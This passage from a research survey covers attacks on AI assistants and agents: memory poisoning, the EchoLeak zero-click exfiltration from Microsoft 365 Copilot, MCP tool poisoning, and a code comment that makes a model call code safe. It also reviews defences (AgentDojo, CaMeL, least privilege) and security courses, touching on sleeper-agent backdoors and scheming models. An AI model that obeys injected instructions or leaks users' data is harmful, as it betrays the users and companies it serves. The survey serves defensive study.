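These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Its examples of serious harm, such as a small business losing its reserves after biased advice about cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. Still, Pulipaka and colleagues found commercial messages among the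 easiest false memories to plant, so some attempts probably worked.

The buttons don't fit the usual threat models well, because a third party writes the request but it reaches the assistant as the user's own message. Defences that treat only documents and tool results as untrusted offer no protection against them.

### Why prompt-injection filters miss false memories

Dash and colleagues tested four published defences against prompt injection on content designed to poison memory. The defences detected between 23% and 68% of the attacks. The best of them, PromptArmor, raised false alarms on only 1% of harmless texts, but two others did so on about half.

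The detection rate depended heavily on what the hostile text looked like. PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with visible signs such as explicit instructions, but 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. The other three defences showed the same pattern. Retraining or adapting the defences for memory poisoning helped two of them modestly and made PromptArmor slightly worse.

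Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. When they asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it flagged 85% of hostile messages worded as commands, but only 6% of those worded as facts or polite requests. A message about a colleague's new email address is normal in an office, and a filter can't determine from the wording whether it is true. The same problem weakens the defences against false passages in a document collection.

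### Checks before an entry is stored

The easiest defence to add is a system prompt warning against storing memories when outside content says to. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a simple warning did little for GPT-5.4, which still stored 96.8% of the false preferences. A longer warning, which they improved through automated testing, reduced this to zero, and the models still saved what users asked them to save. But against an adaptive attack, the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6, while it stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

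Torres and colleagues instead use a separate model to check each entry before the assistant stores it. The strictest version scores the entry on seven criteria, including how trustworthy its source is and whether it could change the assistant's behaviour. A second check screens entries when the assistant retrieves them. With both checks, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on three of the four models, and 20% succeeded on the fourth, a small Llama model. The assistants' answers to ordinary questions became slightly less accurate, and Llama also blocked many legitimate entries. Each check requires extra calls to a model, and the researchers did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

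Checking entries one at a time has a more basic limit, because some entries look harmless when the assistant stores them and become harmful only in combination with others or in a particular later situation. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) built 1,227 test cases and tried them on ten models. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of cases. Checks at the time of writing stopped many entries that were openly harmful on their own, but did much worse on those that depended on other entries or a later situation.

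An agent can also store less. Dash and colleagues ran both of their agents on the same model, but HERMES saves information much more readily than OpenClaw and stored 67% of the hostile entries, compared with 34%. The difference grew at the next stage, because HERMES loads its memory automatically while OpenClaw has to search for it. Averaged over the kinds of attack, about 43% of attempts against HERMES influenced a later session, compared with about 5% against OpenClaw. However, an assistant that stores less will also forget more of what its user wanted it to remember.

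### Sources, review, expiry and separation

A record of where each entry came from would let an assistant give less weight to claims from strangers. Dash and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Keeping the record accurate is difficult. Many systems summarise and merge entries, so one note may combine the user's words with a stranger's. If an agent has already acted on a false entry, its note about that action will look like its own experience. The record would also have to identify requests from "Summarize with AI" buttons, which appear to come from the user.

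Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's stored memories, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory if they have clicked a suspicious link. This needs no new features where the settings already exist, but it relies on users to remember to check and to spot a false entry written to look plausible. Deleting a false entry may also leave later copies of it. An assistant could ask for confirmation before it stores anything, but people who see these requests every day may stop reading them. Pulipaka and colleagues name user review, deletion and source records as defences that still need systematic testing.

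An expiry date would limit how long a false entry can do harm. Even without one, harmful actions became rarer over time with four of the five systems in the longest MemoryDojo sequences, which ran to 60 sessions. With Letta, which always keeps some information in the model's context, they stayed at about 15% of tasks. Expiry would also delete true entries, so users would have to repeat their preferences. Copies of a false entry would expire later than the original.

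Separating memories limits how far a false entry can spread. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent the basic form of MINJA. Separating memories by kind of work would also help, since agents using four of the five systems in MemoryDojo sometimes acted on a false entry while working in a field the attacker had not targeted.

Reading memory more selectively has a similar effect. In *Hidden in Memory*, a system that always returned the five most similar entries recalled false instructions for agents in at least 98% of unrelated tasks, compared with 13% to 19% when a model chose which entries were relevant. Neither method prevents the assistant from recalling a false entry during the work that entry was written for. Separation is also less convenient. If the help assistant kept everything it learned from a customer's emails in a file for that customer alone, an employee would have to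 explain a delivery problem again for every other customer it affected.

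## Tool misuse: EchoLeak, and a defence that limits what an agent can do

A false memory about where to send refund confirmations causes damage mainly through tool misuse, so it does little harm in an assistant that can't send anything. Commercial office assistants have much the same tools as the help assistant. In June 2025, Aim Security published an attack on one of them, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft programs. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

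### One email to an employee

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, describes an attacker outside the company who had no account there and could not query Copilot. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions, and produce an answer that leaked confidential data to the attacker.

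The employee didn't have to click on anything, because software that displays an answer often loads parts of it, such as pictures, from the internet automatically. When it requests a picture, the address can contain data, which goes to the server that holds the picture. Security researchers call attacks that need no click "zero-click". Someone at the company still had to use Copilot, but only for ordinary work.

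The attacker could have reached everything Copilot had access to. Cybersecurity Dive lists chat histories, Teams conversations, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry for EchoLeak in a Spanish government database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and classes it as command injection, a category from ordinary software security.

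The attack got past Copilot's existing defences, which included a classifier that looked for prompt injection, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and browser rules that limited which sites the page could load content from. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. Few people could have written the email, although anyone could have sent it. Aim's work shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have succeeded.

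Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim waited until June to publish. Customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix, and Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any of them. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss also knew of no evidence that anyone had been targeted, but he said Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed.

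Aim described EchoLeak as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended variant of attacks he had seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions seem fair. Greshake and colleagues had predicted this kind of theft in 2023, but EchoLeak affected a product with access to whole companies' files and required less action from the victim.

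### The confused deputy

An attacker could use EchoLeak without stealing a password or breaking into an account, because Copilot was allowed to read the employee's files. In David C's terms, Copilot was a confused deputy, using its authority for the wrong party. Ordinary access control checks whether a program may open a file, but not whose wishes the program is carrying out, since with ordinary software the answer is usually obvious.

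Agents make this worse by holding their authority for a long time. *AGENTCAP* (2026) points out that an agent's credentials often stay valid for a whole session, so an injected instruction doesn't need to bypass any permission check. If the help assistant receives permission at 9 a.m. to read files and send email, an injected instruction in any text it reads that day can exploit both permissions. The mail server will accept the email because the assistant is authorised to send it.

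The traditional remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its current task. Natanzi and Tang recommend this for agents' tools, and suggest that sensitive tools also show a preview, require confirmation and let the user undo the action. For agents that write code, Willison suggests supplying only passwords for test accounts with strict spending limits, since an attacker who steals one can't do much with it.

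### Three conditions for stealing data

Developers need some way to tell which combinations of tools are dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed a simple test. An agent is at risk of leaking data if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has a way to send information out. The help assistant meets all three conditions:

| Condition | In the help assistant | What the company would lose by removing it |
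|---|---|---|
| Private data | Company documents and notes on employees | Answers to most internal questions |
| Untrusted content | Customers' emails | Help with customers' requests |
| A way out | Sending email, loading outside pictures or pages | Automatic replies and web access |

Willison thinks the route by which data leaves is usually the easiest to remove. The assistant could write a draft and leave the employee to send it. The company would also have to stop the assistant from loading outside pictures and web pages, since any request to an outside server can carry data. Makers of AI products have mostly fixed leaks like EchoLeak by closing the particular route the data took. They can't do this for people who connect tools from different suppliers on their own.

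OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says the setting does not stop ChatGPT from reading injected instructions, which could still make its answers wrong. Willison likes the setting because ordinary software enforces the limit, without relying on a model's judgement. He also takes its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined attacker.

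The test covers data theft, so an agent that passes it may still be unsafe in other ways. An assistant that can issue refunds could pay the wrong person after reading a hostile email, even if it had no access to confidential files.

### Hostile tool descriptions

People who connect their own tools often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for linking assistants to other applications. Each tool comes with a description, which becomes part of the model's input. On 1 April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs warned in its *MCP Security Notification* that a hostile supplier could put instructions for the model into a description. It called this a tool poisoning attack and named Anthropic, OpenAI, the automation service Zapier and the code editor Cursor among those susceptible.

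The attacker must persuade someone to connect a tool, which is harder than sending an email. But the attacker's text then reaches the model before any work has begun, and most users never see it. Willison also warns that a tool that was harmless when the user approved it can change later, and that one supplier's tool can interfere with calls to another's. Least privilege helps only partly, because the model may read the descriptions of all connected tools even when it needs just one.

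### Two cases from July 2026

Anthropic fixed a leak in its Claude chatbot in July 2026 that met all three of Willison's conditions. Claude remembers things about its users from earlier conversations, and it can open web pages. Ayush Paul, who found the leak, set up a website that got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Claude had no email account and sent the data out just by opening web pages. Anthropic had restricted which addresses Claude could open to prevent this, but the restriction had a gap. According to Willison, the company said it had already found the problem itself, and it has since tightened the restriction.

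Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a different kind of confused deputy. Manifold Security found that other extensions in a user's browser could trigger built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The assistant could not distinguish their requests from the user's own. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking. The attacker needs an extension in the victim's browser, but no injected text. Training the model to ignore instructions in web pages would not help, because the fault is in the software around the model.

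### AgentDojo: two scores for every agent

A company could make the help assistant perfectly safe by switching it off. Tests of a defence therefore have to measure whether the agent still does its job. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built what has become the standard test for this. It simulates four settings, with made-up emails, bank accounts and bookings that the agent can read and change through its tools. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or reserving a hotel, and 27 attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Every task is paired with every goal in the same setting:

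| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo measures an agent's usefulness by the share of the 97 tasks it completes when nobody attacks it. It measures security by the attack success rate, which is the share of the 629 attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A third figure combines the two: the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything harmful. An agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would also score zero for usefulness.

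Ordinary programs compute these scores by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, for example to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

The best models of 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too. Attack success also varied widely by setting. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read. Attacks never achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to do two unrelated harmful things.

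Addressing the model and the user by their correct names raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o only slightly, from 45.8% to 47.7%, while guessing either name wrong cut it to about 23%.

One defence in these tests applied least privilege. Before reading any outside content, the agent chose the tools that the task needed and gave up the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails would keep the tool for reading them but lose the one for sending them. This reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only involved reading, while the attacker wanted to change or send something.

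The method can't help when the user's task and the attacker's goal need the same tools, which was true of 17% of the cases. The help assistant's usual work falls into this group. To send a refund policy to the customer who wrote in today, it needs to read the customer's email and send a reply. The method also fails if the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

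*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), by a team at Google DeepMind, deals with this harder case through a defence called CaMeL. CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and which divides an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model can call tools but never sees outside content, and a quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools.

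The DeepMind team pointed out a weakness in Willison's design. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a document to a customer whose address is in an email. The privileged model plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and a hidden instruction in the email can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

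Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the new system deals with this. The privileged model reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For the help assistant, the program might look like this:

```
email = latest_customer_email()
address = ask_reader("Which address should the reply go to?", email)
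document = get_document("refund policy")
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a fixed type, in this case an email address. The privileged model never sees the email or the answer. If the email contains an instruction to delete every file, no files are deleted, because the quarantined model can't delete files and the program contains no such step. An attacker can change the values in the program but not its steps.

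A third component, the interpreter, is ordinary software. It runs the program line by line and attaches tags, which the DeepMind team calls capabilities, to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds. One records the sources that a value came from, and the other records who may read it. When the program computes a value z from two others, x and y, the tags combine roughly as follows:

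sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

∪ means that z has every source that x or y has, so anything computed from a stranger's email stays marked as coming from a stranger. ∩ means that only people who may read both x and y may read z. If the assistant combines a public price list with a confidential discount, the result is confidential.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the tags and either allows or blocks the call. The company can have the interpreter ask the user instead of blocking the call.

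### One email allowed and one blocked

Suppose the company's policy lets the agent send an email if the address came from the employee or the company's contact list, or if everyone is allowed to read the contents.

An employee asks the assistant to send the refund policy to the customer who wrote in today. The program is the same as the one above. The address came from the customer's email, so the first part of the security policy does not apply. But the second part does, because the refund policy is a public document, so the interpreter allows the call. If a hidden instruction had changed the address, the document would have gone to a stranger instead of the customer, but no confidential information would have leaked.

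Later, the employee asks the assistant to send the customer "whatever document they need". The program now calls the quarantined model twice, once for the address and once for the document's name. This time, the email contains a hidden instruction, so the quarantined model returns a stranger's address and the name of the salary file. The interpreter fetches the file, which is tagged as readable only by the personnel department, and then reaches the line that sends the email.

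| | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the address | Customer's email | Customer's email |
| Document | Refund policy | Salary file |
| Who may read it | Anyone | Personnel department |
| Decision | Allowed | Blocked |

CaMeL still worked in the second case, even though the attack completely fooled the quarantined model. The defence doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so more persuasive wording would not have helped the attacker. Willison contrasts this with defences that add another layer of AI to detect, say, 99% of attacks, because an attacker can keep looking for one of the remaining 1%. An attacker would do better to look for a mistake in CaMeL's interpreter or in the company's policies.

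The same policy would also stop some legitimate emails. If the customer needed a copy of their own contract, but the contract's tag allowed only employees to read it, the interpreter would block the email. The company would have to add the customer to the contract's readers, or an employee would have to approve the message.

### Usefulness and cost

The DeepMind team reports that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but its protection can make an agent much less useful for some kinds of work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved its usefulness, probably because banking tasks often require the agent to act on untrusted data. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to take the account number from the bill, and a strict policy refuses to send money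 to an account number from an untrusted source. Only 16 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are banking tasks, so failing half of them would lower the overall score by at most about eight percentage points.

CaMeL is also slower than an ordinary agent. *ToolFence* (2026), which compares it with other defences, explains that the privileged model has to write a whole program, whereas an ordinary agent only names the next tool. If the program contains an error, the model has to rewrite it, and every piece of outside text requires a call to the quarantined model.

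A smaller, cheaper quarantined model may offset part of the cost, since finding an address in an email is easier than writing a program. That model could run on the user's own computer. The company that supplies the privileged model would then see the user's request but none of the emails or files.

Somebody also has to write and update the policies, which the DeepMind team names as an important limitation. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

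### Asking a person

When a policy can't settle whether to allow a call, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it, as many other agents do before risky actions. The DeepMind team warns of user fatigue, in which people who see too many of these requests start to approve everything.

Anthropic published evidence on this in August 2026. According to Willison, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and partway through each session one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic reports that auto mode, its automatic safeguard, would have blocked 89% of these actions.

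Adding a human check to the automatic one would not help much at these rates. If auto mode misses 11% of dangerous actions and people approve 86.4% of what reaches them, about 9.5% still get through:

0.11 × 0.864 ≈ 0.095

This assumes that people do no better or worse on the actions that auto mode misses. They might do better if they saw fewer requests, which is a reason to ask rarely. CaMeL has an advantage because it can show the user exactly what is wrong, for instance that the address came from a stranger's email. The study did not test requests that included such details.

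Anthropic has made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. It paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation. He doubts it could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job. He still prefers to keep dangerous tools and data away from agents.

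### What CaMeL does not stop

CaMeL controls where information goes and what the agent does, but it doesn't check whether information is true. If a customer's email falsely claims that a manager has promised a refund, and the employee asks for a summary, the summary may repeat the claim. The interpreter would not block this, because the employee is allowed to read the email. The AgentDojo paper had already described this limit. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, one hotel's listing could contain text that makes the model always choose that hotel. Separating the planner from the listings would not prevent this, because the attacker only wants to change the answer.

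False passages in a document collection cause the same problem. CaMeL could record which file an answer about refunds came from, and a policy could block actions based on unapproved files, but CaMeL could not detect that an approved file was wrong.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as fully trusted. That request can contain a third party's words if the user clicks one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found on company websites, or copies hostile text from a web page. The privileged model would then include the attacker's steps in its plan. Hostile tool descriptions probably cause a similar problem, because the planner needs those descriptions to use its tools.

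Work that can't be planned in advance is also difficult for CaMeL. An employee might tell the assistant to do whatever a customer's email asks, within reason. The privileged model can't write a program for this because it isn't allowed to read the email. AgentDojo contains few such tasks, so its results may overstate how well CaMeL works. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, deliberately adds them. According to *StepGuard* (2026), it includes longer tasks, plans that have to change along the way, and helpful third-party instructions that the agent should follow.

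Finally, the tags protect information only if they stay attached to it everywhere. Garby and colleagues found cases in CaMeL where they don't, which let a program reveal something about a secret without the interpreter detecting it. They don't think CaMeL's developers were careless. Researchers have known for decades that this kind of tracking is easy to get wrong, particularly where the tracked part of a system connects to the rest. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete, and the DeepMind team called for formal work on this.

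### Work since 2025

Garby and colleagues supplied such a proof for LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, in which every value carries a tag. They proved a form of noninterference. Roughly, if two runs of a program differ only in their secret inputs, an outsider who sees the public results can't tell which run was which. The same idea applies to untrusted inputs and trusted actions. As is usual in this field, the proof allows that an outsider may still learn something from whether a program finishes. A computer has checked the proof, which covers the software that actually runs the agent.

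An agent built in this language was about as useful on AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, or about 0.15%. The proof guarantees that the software enforces the policies, but a policy can still permit something the user did not want, so such attacks can still succeed.

Nikolaou and colleagues addressed a different limitation. CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, while the program is running. If the last step of a long task breaks a policy, the agent has already done all the earlier work. Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole program before it starts. They give the example of an agent that helps a company's security staff and may disconnect a computer from the network only after someone has approved it:

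Always( isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host, isolation) )

CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of all the paths it could take and checks that this rule holds at every point on every path. If it finds a path that breaks the rule, it shows that path to the privileged model, which can add the missing request for approval. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules that something must eventually happen, such as that the agent must close every ticket it opens. CaMeL has no natural way to express such a rule, because no single tool call breaks it. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe program.

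Other researchers have adapted the approach to different kinds of agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of cooperating agents and tests it with five language models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. *CapLite* (2026) defends agents that run on small models, without relying on the model to write any part of the security mechanism. In one of its comparisons, small models without a defence completed 47.2% of AgentDojo's tasks on average, and attacks succeeded in 16.9% of cases.

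*AGENTCAP*, from November 2026, replaces session-long credentials with permission for each tool call. A separate gateway checks this permission, including where each value in the call came from, before passing the call to the tool. For example, it can refuse an account number from an untrusted source and still allow payments the user has authorised. *AGENTCAP* works with MCP, so it could protect tools made by different suppliers. It also includes a program that checks a company's policies before they are used and identifies combinations that allow too much or too little.

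## Security courses and taxonomies: how the subject is taught

CaMeL uses ideas from traditional software security, while StruQ and SecAlign change how the model is trained. Students need some background in both security and machine learning to follow this work. Some university lecturers add attacks on language models to a general security course, some add them to a course on adversarial machine learning, and some build a new course around them.

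### Three lectures at Berkeley

CS 161, Berkeley's general course on computer security, included three lectures on AI by Popa in spring 2026. About half of the first lecture explains how generative AI works, from training to embeddings and RAG. Popa then divides the threats into three categories: people can attack an AI model or the computers that run it, people can use AI to attack others, and AI models can act against their users' wishes. Prompt injection, poisoning and tool misuse belong to the first category.

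Within that category, Popa sorts attacks on the model by when they happen, as researchers did for image classifiers. Data poisoning happens during training. The attacks during use are prompt injection, jailbreaking, "other adversarial examples", stealing a model or its data, and RAG poisoning. The word "other" implies that prompt injections and jailbreaks are also adversarial examples. This is thin evidence, since it is one word on a slide, but Popa also defines robustness the same way for all of these attacks, as working correctly despite hostile or unfamiliar inputs.

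Image classifiers still provide some of the main examples. Popa first explains data poisoning with BadNets, the 2017 experiments with hidden triggers in pictures. The second lecture covers the chatbot jailbreak suffixes that Zou and colleagues found by automated search, and then an adversarial example, an altered road sign that a classifier reads as a 45 mph speed limit.

The rest of the second lecture is broader, covering ways to copy a model by collecting its answers and ways to extract text from its training data. It then covers conventional computer security, including firewalls, access control and hardware enclaves, which keep data encrypted even if an attacker controls the operating system. Popa ends with AI-assisted cyberattacks, models that scheme against their developers, and the use of AI for defence.

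The whole third lecture is about prompt injection. Popa distinguishes direct from indirect injection and gives examples in which the hostile text targets an agent's tools, appears in an image or audio, or appears in a code comment. In the last example, a user asks for a security review, and the comment makes the model report that the code is safe.

Popa also distinguishes three ways of testing a model. Red-teamers look for new attacks, but they usually report only the ones that worked, so their reports can't be used to calculate a success rate. A fixed list of attacks gives a rate, but Popa says leading models already score 100% on such lists. In an adaptive test, an attacking model keeps changing its prompts until one succeeds, often starting from the fixed list.

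Popa teaches several layers of defence. Some depend on a model to handle injections correctly, such as further training and classifiers to detect them. Others limit the system around the model through fixed policies, human approval and least privilege. The slides state that defences inside the model "do not currently suffice".

Students need only the general idea of how developers train a model to resist injection, according to a note on the slide. The part on classifiers is more demanding because it presents a design problem. If a classifier detects an injection, the application can refuse to answer, which Popa calls punting. But if the detection is a false positive, the user loses a legitimate answer. The application can instead warn the model that the input contains an injection and tell it to ignore that part. The user still gets help this way, but the defense depends on the model obeying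 the warning.

The three lectures cover the attacks very unevenly. Prompt injection takes up one lecture and part of another, RAG poisoning appears only as an item in a list, and memory poisoning does not appear by name.

### Two courses at Northeastern

Alina Oprea, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, has taught two courses on the subject at Northeastern University. In *Trustworthy Generative AI*, she covered prompt injection in the same lecture as evasion, the usual name for attacks that use adversarial examples (Oprea, 2024). A year later, in *AI Security and Privacy*, she gave each its own session (Oprea, 2025). The table compares the two schedules.

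| Topic | Fall 2024 | Fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Shared a session with prompt injection | One session |
| Poisoning of classifiers | One session | One session |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaking | One session on jailbreaking, and parts of two others | Two sessions |
| Defences against both | One session, and one on wider safety measures | One session |
| Poisoning of language models | Two sessions | One session |
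| RAG poisoning | One session | No session |
| Agents | Part of a session, on privacy | One session on security and one on privacy |

The 2024 course was about generative AI, while the 2025 course also covers classifiers, which probably explains why evasion got more room. The new session on evasion does not necessarily mean that the field is splitting in two, since injection defences, RAG poisoning and the poisoning of language models already had their own sessions in 2024.

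The reading lists also shifted somewhat toward older material. In 2024, students had to read a paper on jailbreaks, while a well-known paper by Carlini and Wagner on attacking image classifiers was optional. In 2025, the Carlini and Wagner paper became required.

The course dropped its session on RAG poisoning in the same year that it added one on agent security. A course has only about two sessions a week for a term, so a lecturer who adds a topic usually has to drop or shorten another. A missing session therefore doesn't mean that the lecturer considers the attack unimportant.

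Both courses introduce backdoors through *BadNets*, which covers image classifiers. Several weeks later they return to the topic with *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues, which studies language models whose backdoors survive safety training, so students see what changes when the target is a chatbot.

### Four more courses

Jana (2026) begins *ML Security*, a course at Columbia, by asking why machine-learning security differs from traditional security. The first research paper students read is Szegedy and colleagues' introduction of adversarial examples, which is assigned for a session on threat models for modern machine learning and language models. They read OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 a week later.

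A spring seminar at George Mason University (2026) stays closer to older adversarial machine learning. Only two of its 13 teaching sessions have language models in their titles, one on jailbreaking and the other on working out what was in a model's training data. No session is devoted to prompt injection, and two cover defences for classifiers. The required reading for the first of those two is Cohen and colleagues' paper on randomised smoothing.

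Two other courses concentrate on newer systems. *AISec* (Stucki, 2026), at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, focuses mainly on generative AI and agents and takes up to 20 students, mostly PhD students. USC's *Adversarial and Trustworthy Foundation Models* (2026) is a seminar on language models, models that also process images, and agents.

| University | Level | Language-model topics | Classical topics | Practical work |
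|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | After an introductory course in machine learning | Prompt injection, secure prompts, red teaming | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, model stealing | Project (50% of the grade) |
| George Mason | Seminar | Jailbreaking, inference about training data | Evasion, poisoning, backdoors, privacy attacks | Weekly five-minute talk on a paper |
| Chalmers | PhD, with a few master's students | Generative AI and agents | None named in the syllabus | Two programming labs and a project |
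| USC | Advanced graduate | Language models, image-and-text models, agents | None named separately | Project (50%) and experimental assignments (10%) |

In most of these courses, students are expected to do their own research. The final report on a term-long project counts for 40% of the grade in Oprea's course. The Chalmers students have to build simple safety mechanisms and test an AI system in a controlled setting. Stucki lets students use AI tools for some purposes, but they may not have a chatbot invent the attacks or defences they are supposed to work out themselves.

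### What students learn

Few people have measured what students learn from these courses. In one pilot from early 2026, 16 graduate students in cybersecurity spent two weeks attacking a RAG system that their teachers had built from open models for the exercise. They practised prompt injection, jailbreaking and attacks on privacy. Afterwards they averaged 88% on a quiz, and 90% said they felt more confident.

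These results are encouraging, but they can't show how much students learned from the module. That would require comparing their scores after the course with their scores before it, or with those of similar students who did not take it. Greater confidence doesn't prove greater skill either, because a student may feel confident after breaking a practice system and still be unable to protect a real one.

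The group was also very small, at 16 students. Ninety percent of 16 is 14.4, so the figure is either rounded or based on fewer answers. If 14 of the 16 felt more confident, the true share among similar students could be between about 62% and 98%. The pilot does show that a class can try such attacks safely on local models, and other teachers could copy the exercise. It would take a larger study with a comparison group to show whether hands-on attacks teach more than a lecture like Popa's.

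### NIST's two halves

Both of Oprea's courses introduce attacks through the NIST taxonomy, which is partly meant to help universities plan courses. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, lists curriculum development among the uses of the taxonomy's new index, which gives every type of attack an identifier.

NIST published a first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), and later replaced it with a series by Vassilev and colleagues. The 2023 edition, released in January 2024, separated predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from generative AI, such as chatbots. The 2025 edition keeps this division, which predates the recent interest in agents.

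The generative half has changed more. The 2023 edition by Vassilev and colleagues has no section on agents, and it lists "abuse violations" as a possible result of indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition adds sections on agents and benchmarks. It also replaces "abuse" with "misuse", which it treats as a goal of attacks on generative AI in general.

The index makes it possible to count how much the two halves share. It lists 15 types of attack on predictive AI and 13 on generative AI, and five identifiers appear in both lists:

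| Only predictive AI (10) | Both (5) | Only generative AI (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, black-box evasion, model extraction, and seven others | Data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning, model poisoning from a supplier, membership inference | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, prompt extraction, compromising connected resources, and four others |

Four of the five shared types are forms of poisoning. The fifth, membership inference, means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Evasion, the classical attack on images, appears only on the predictive side, and both forms of prompt injection appear only on the generative side. Popa's list separates the two less sharply, placing prompt injections beside "other adversarial examples".

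The count slightly understates the overlap, because the index lists model extraction (stealing information about a model by querying it) only under predictive AI, while Vassilev and colleagues write that it also applies to generative AI. They also trace some generative AI methods back to work on predictive AI. Automated searches for jailbreaks grew out of earlier attacks on text classifiers, and a defence called SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing by changing a prompt at random many times and combining the answers.

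The lists of attacker capabilities for predictive and generative AI differ in a similar way. The generative list has four: control of training data, control of the model, the ability to send queries, and "resource control". The predictive list has all of these except resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while in use. Resource control makes indirect prompt injection possible. An attacker who plants a false passage in a help assistant's document collection also has resource control, but the index has no separate entry for RAG poisoning or memory poisoning.

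Vassilev's slides describe the taxonomy as "maintained annually", but updates have been slower. In May 2026, the OECD's catalogue of AI policies still listed the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues.

### OWASP's two lists

Lecturers who want something closer to a checklist can use OWASP's two lists, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. The August 2026 list for language-model applications, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth and improper output handling tenth. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept the ten categories from 2025, reordered eight and renamed one.

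*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December 2025, matches most of its categories to known incidents. It uses EchoLeak as the example for the first category, "agent goal hijack", rather than for the second, tool misuse. Both labels fit, since an email redirected Copilot, which then leaked data through its normal functions. The choice depends on whether one classifies the attack by how it got in or by what it did next.

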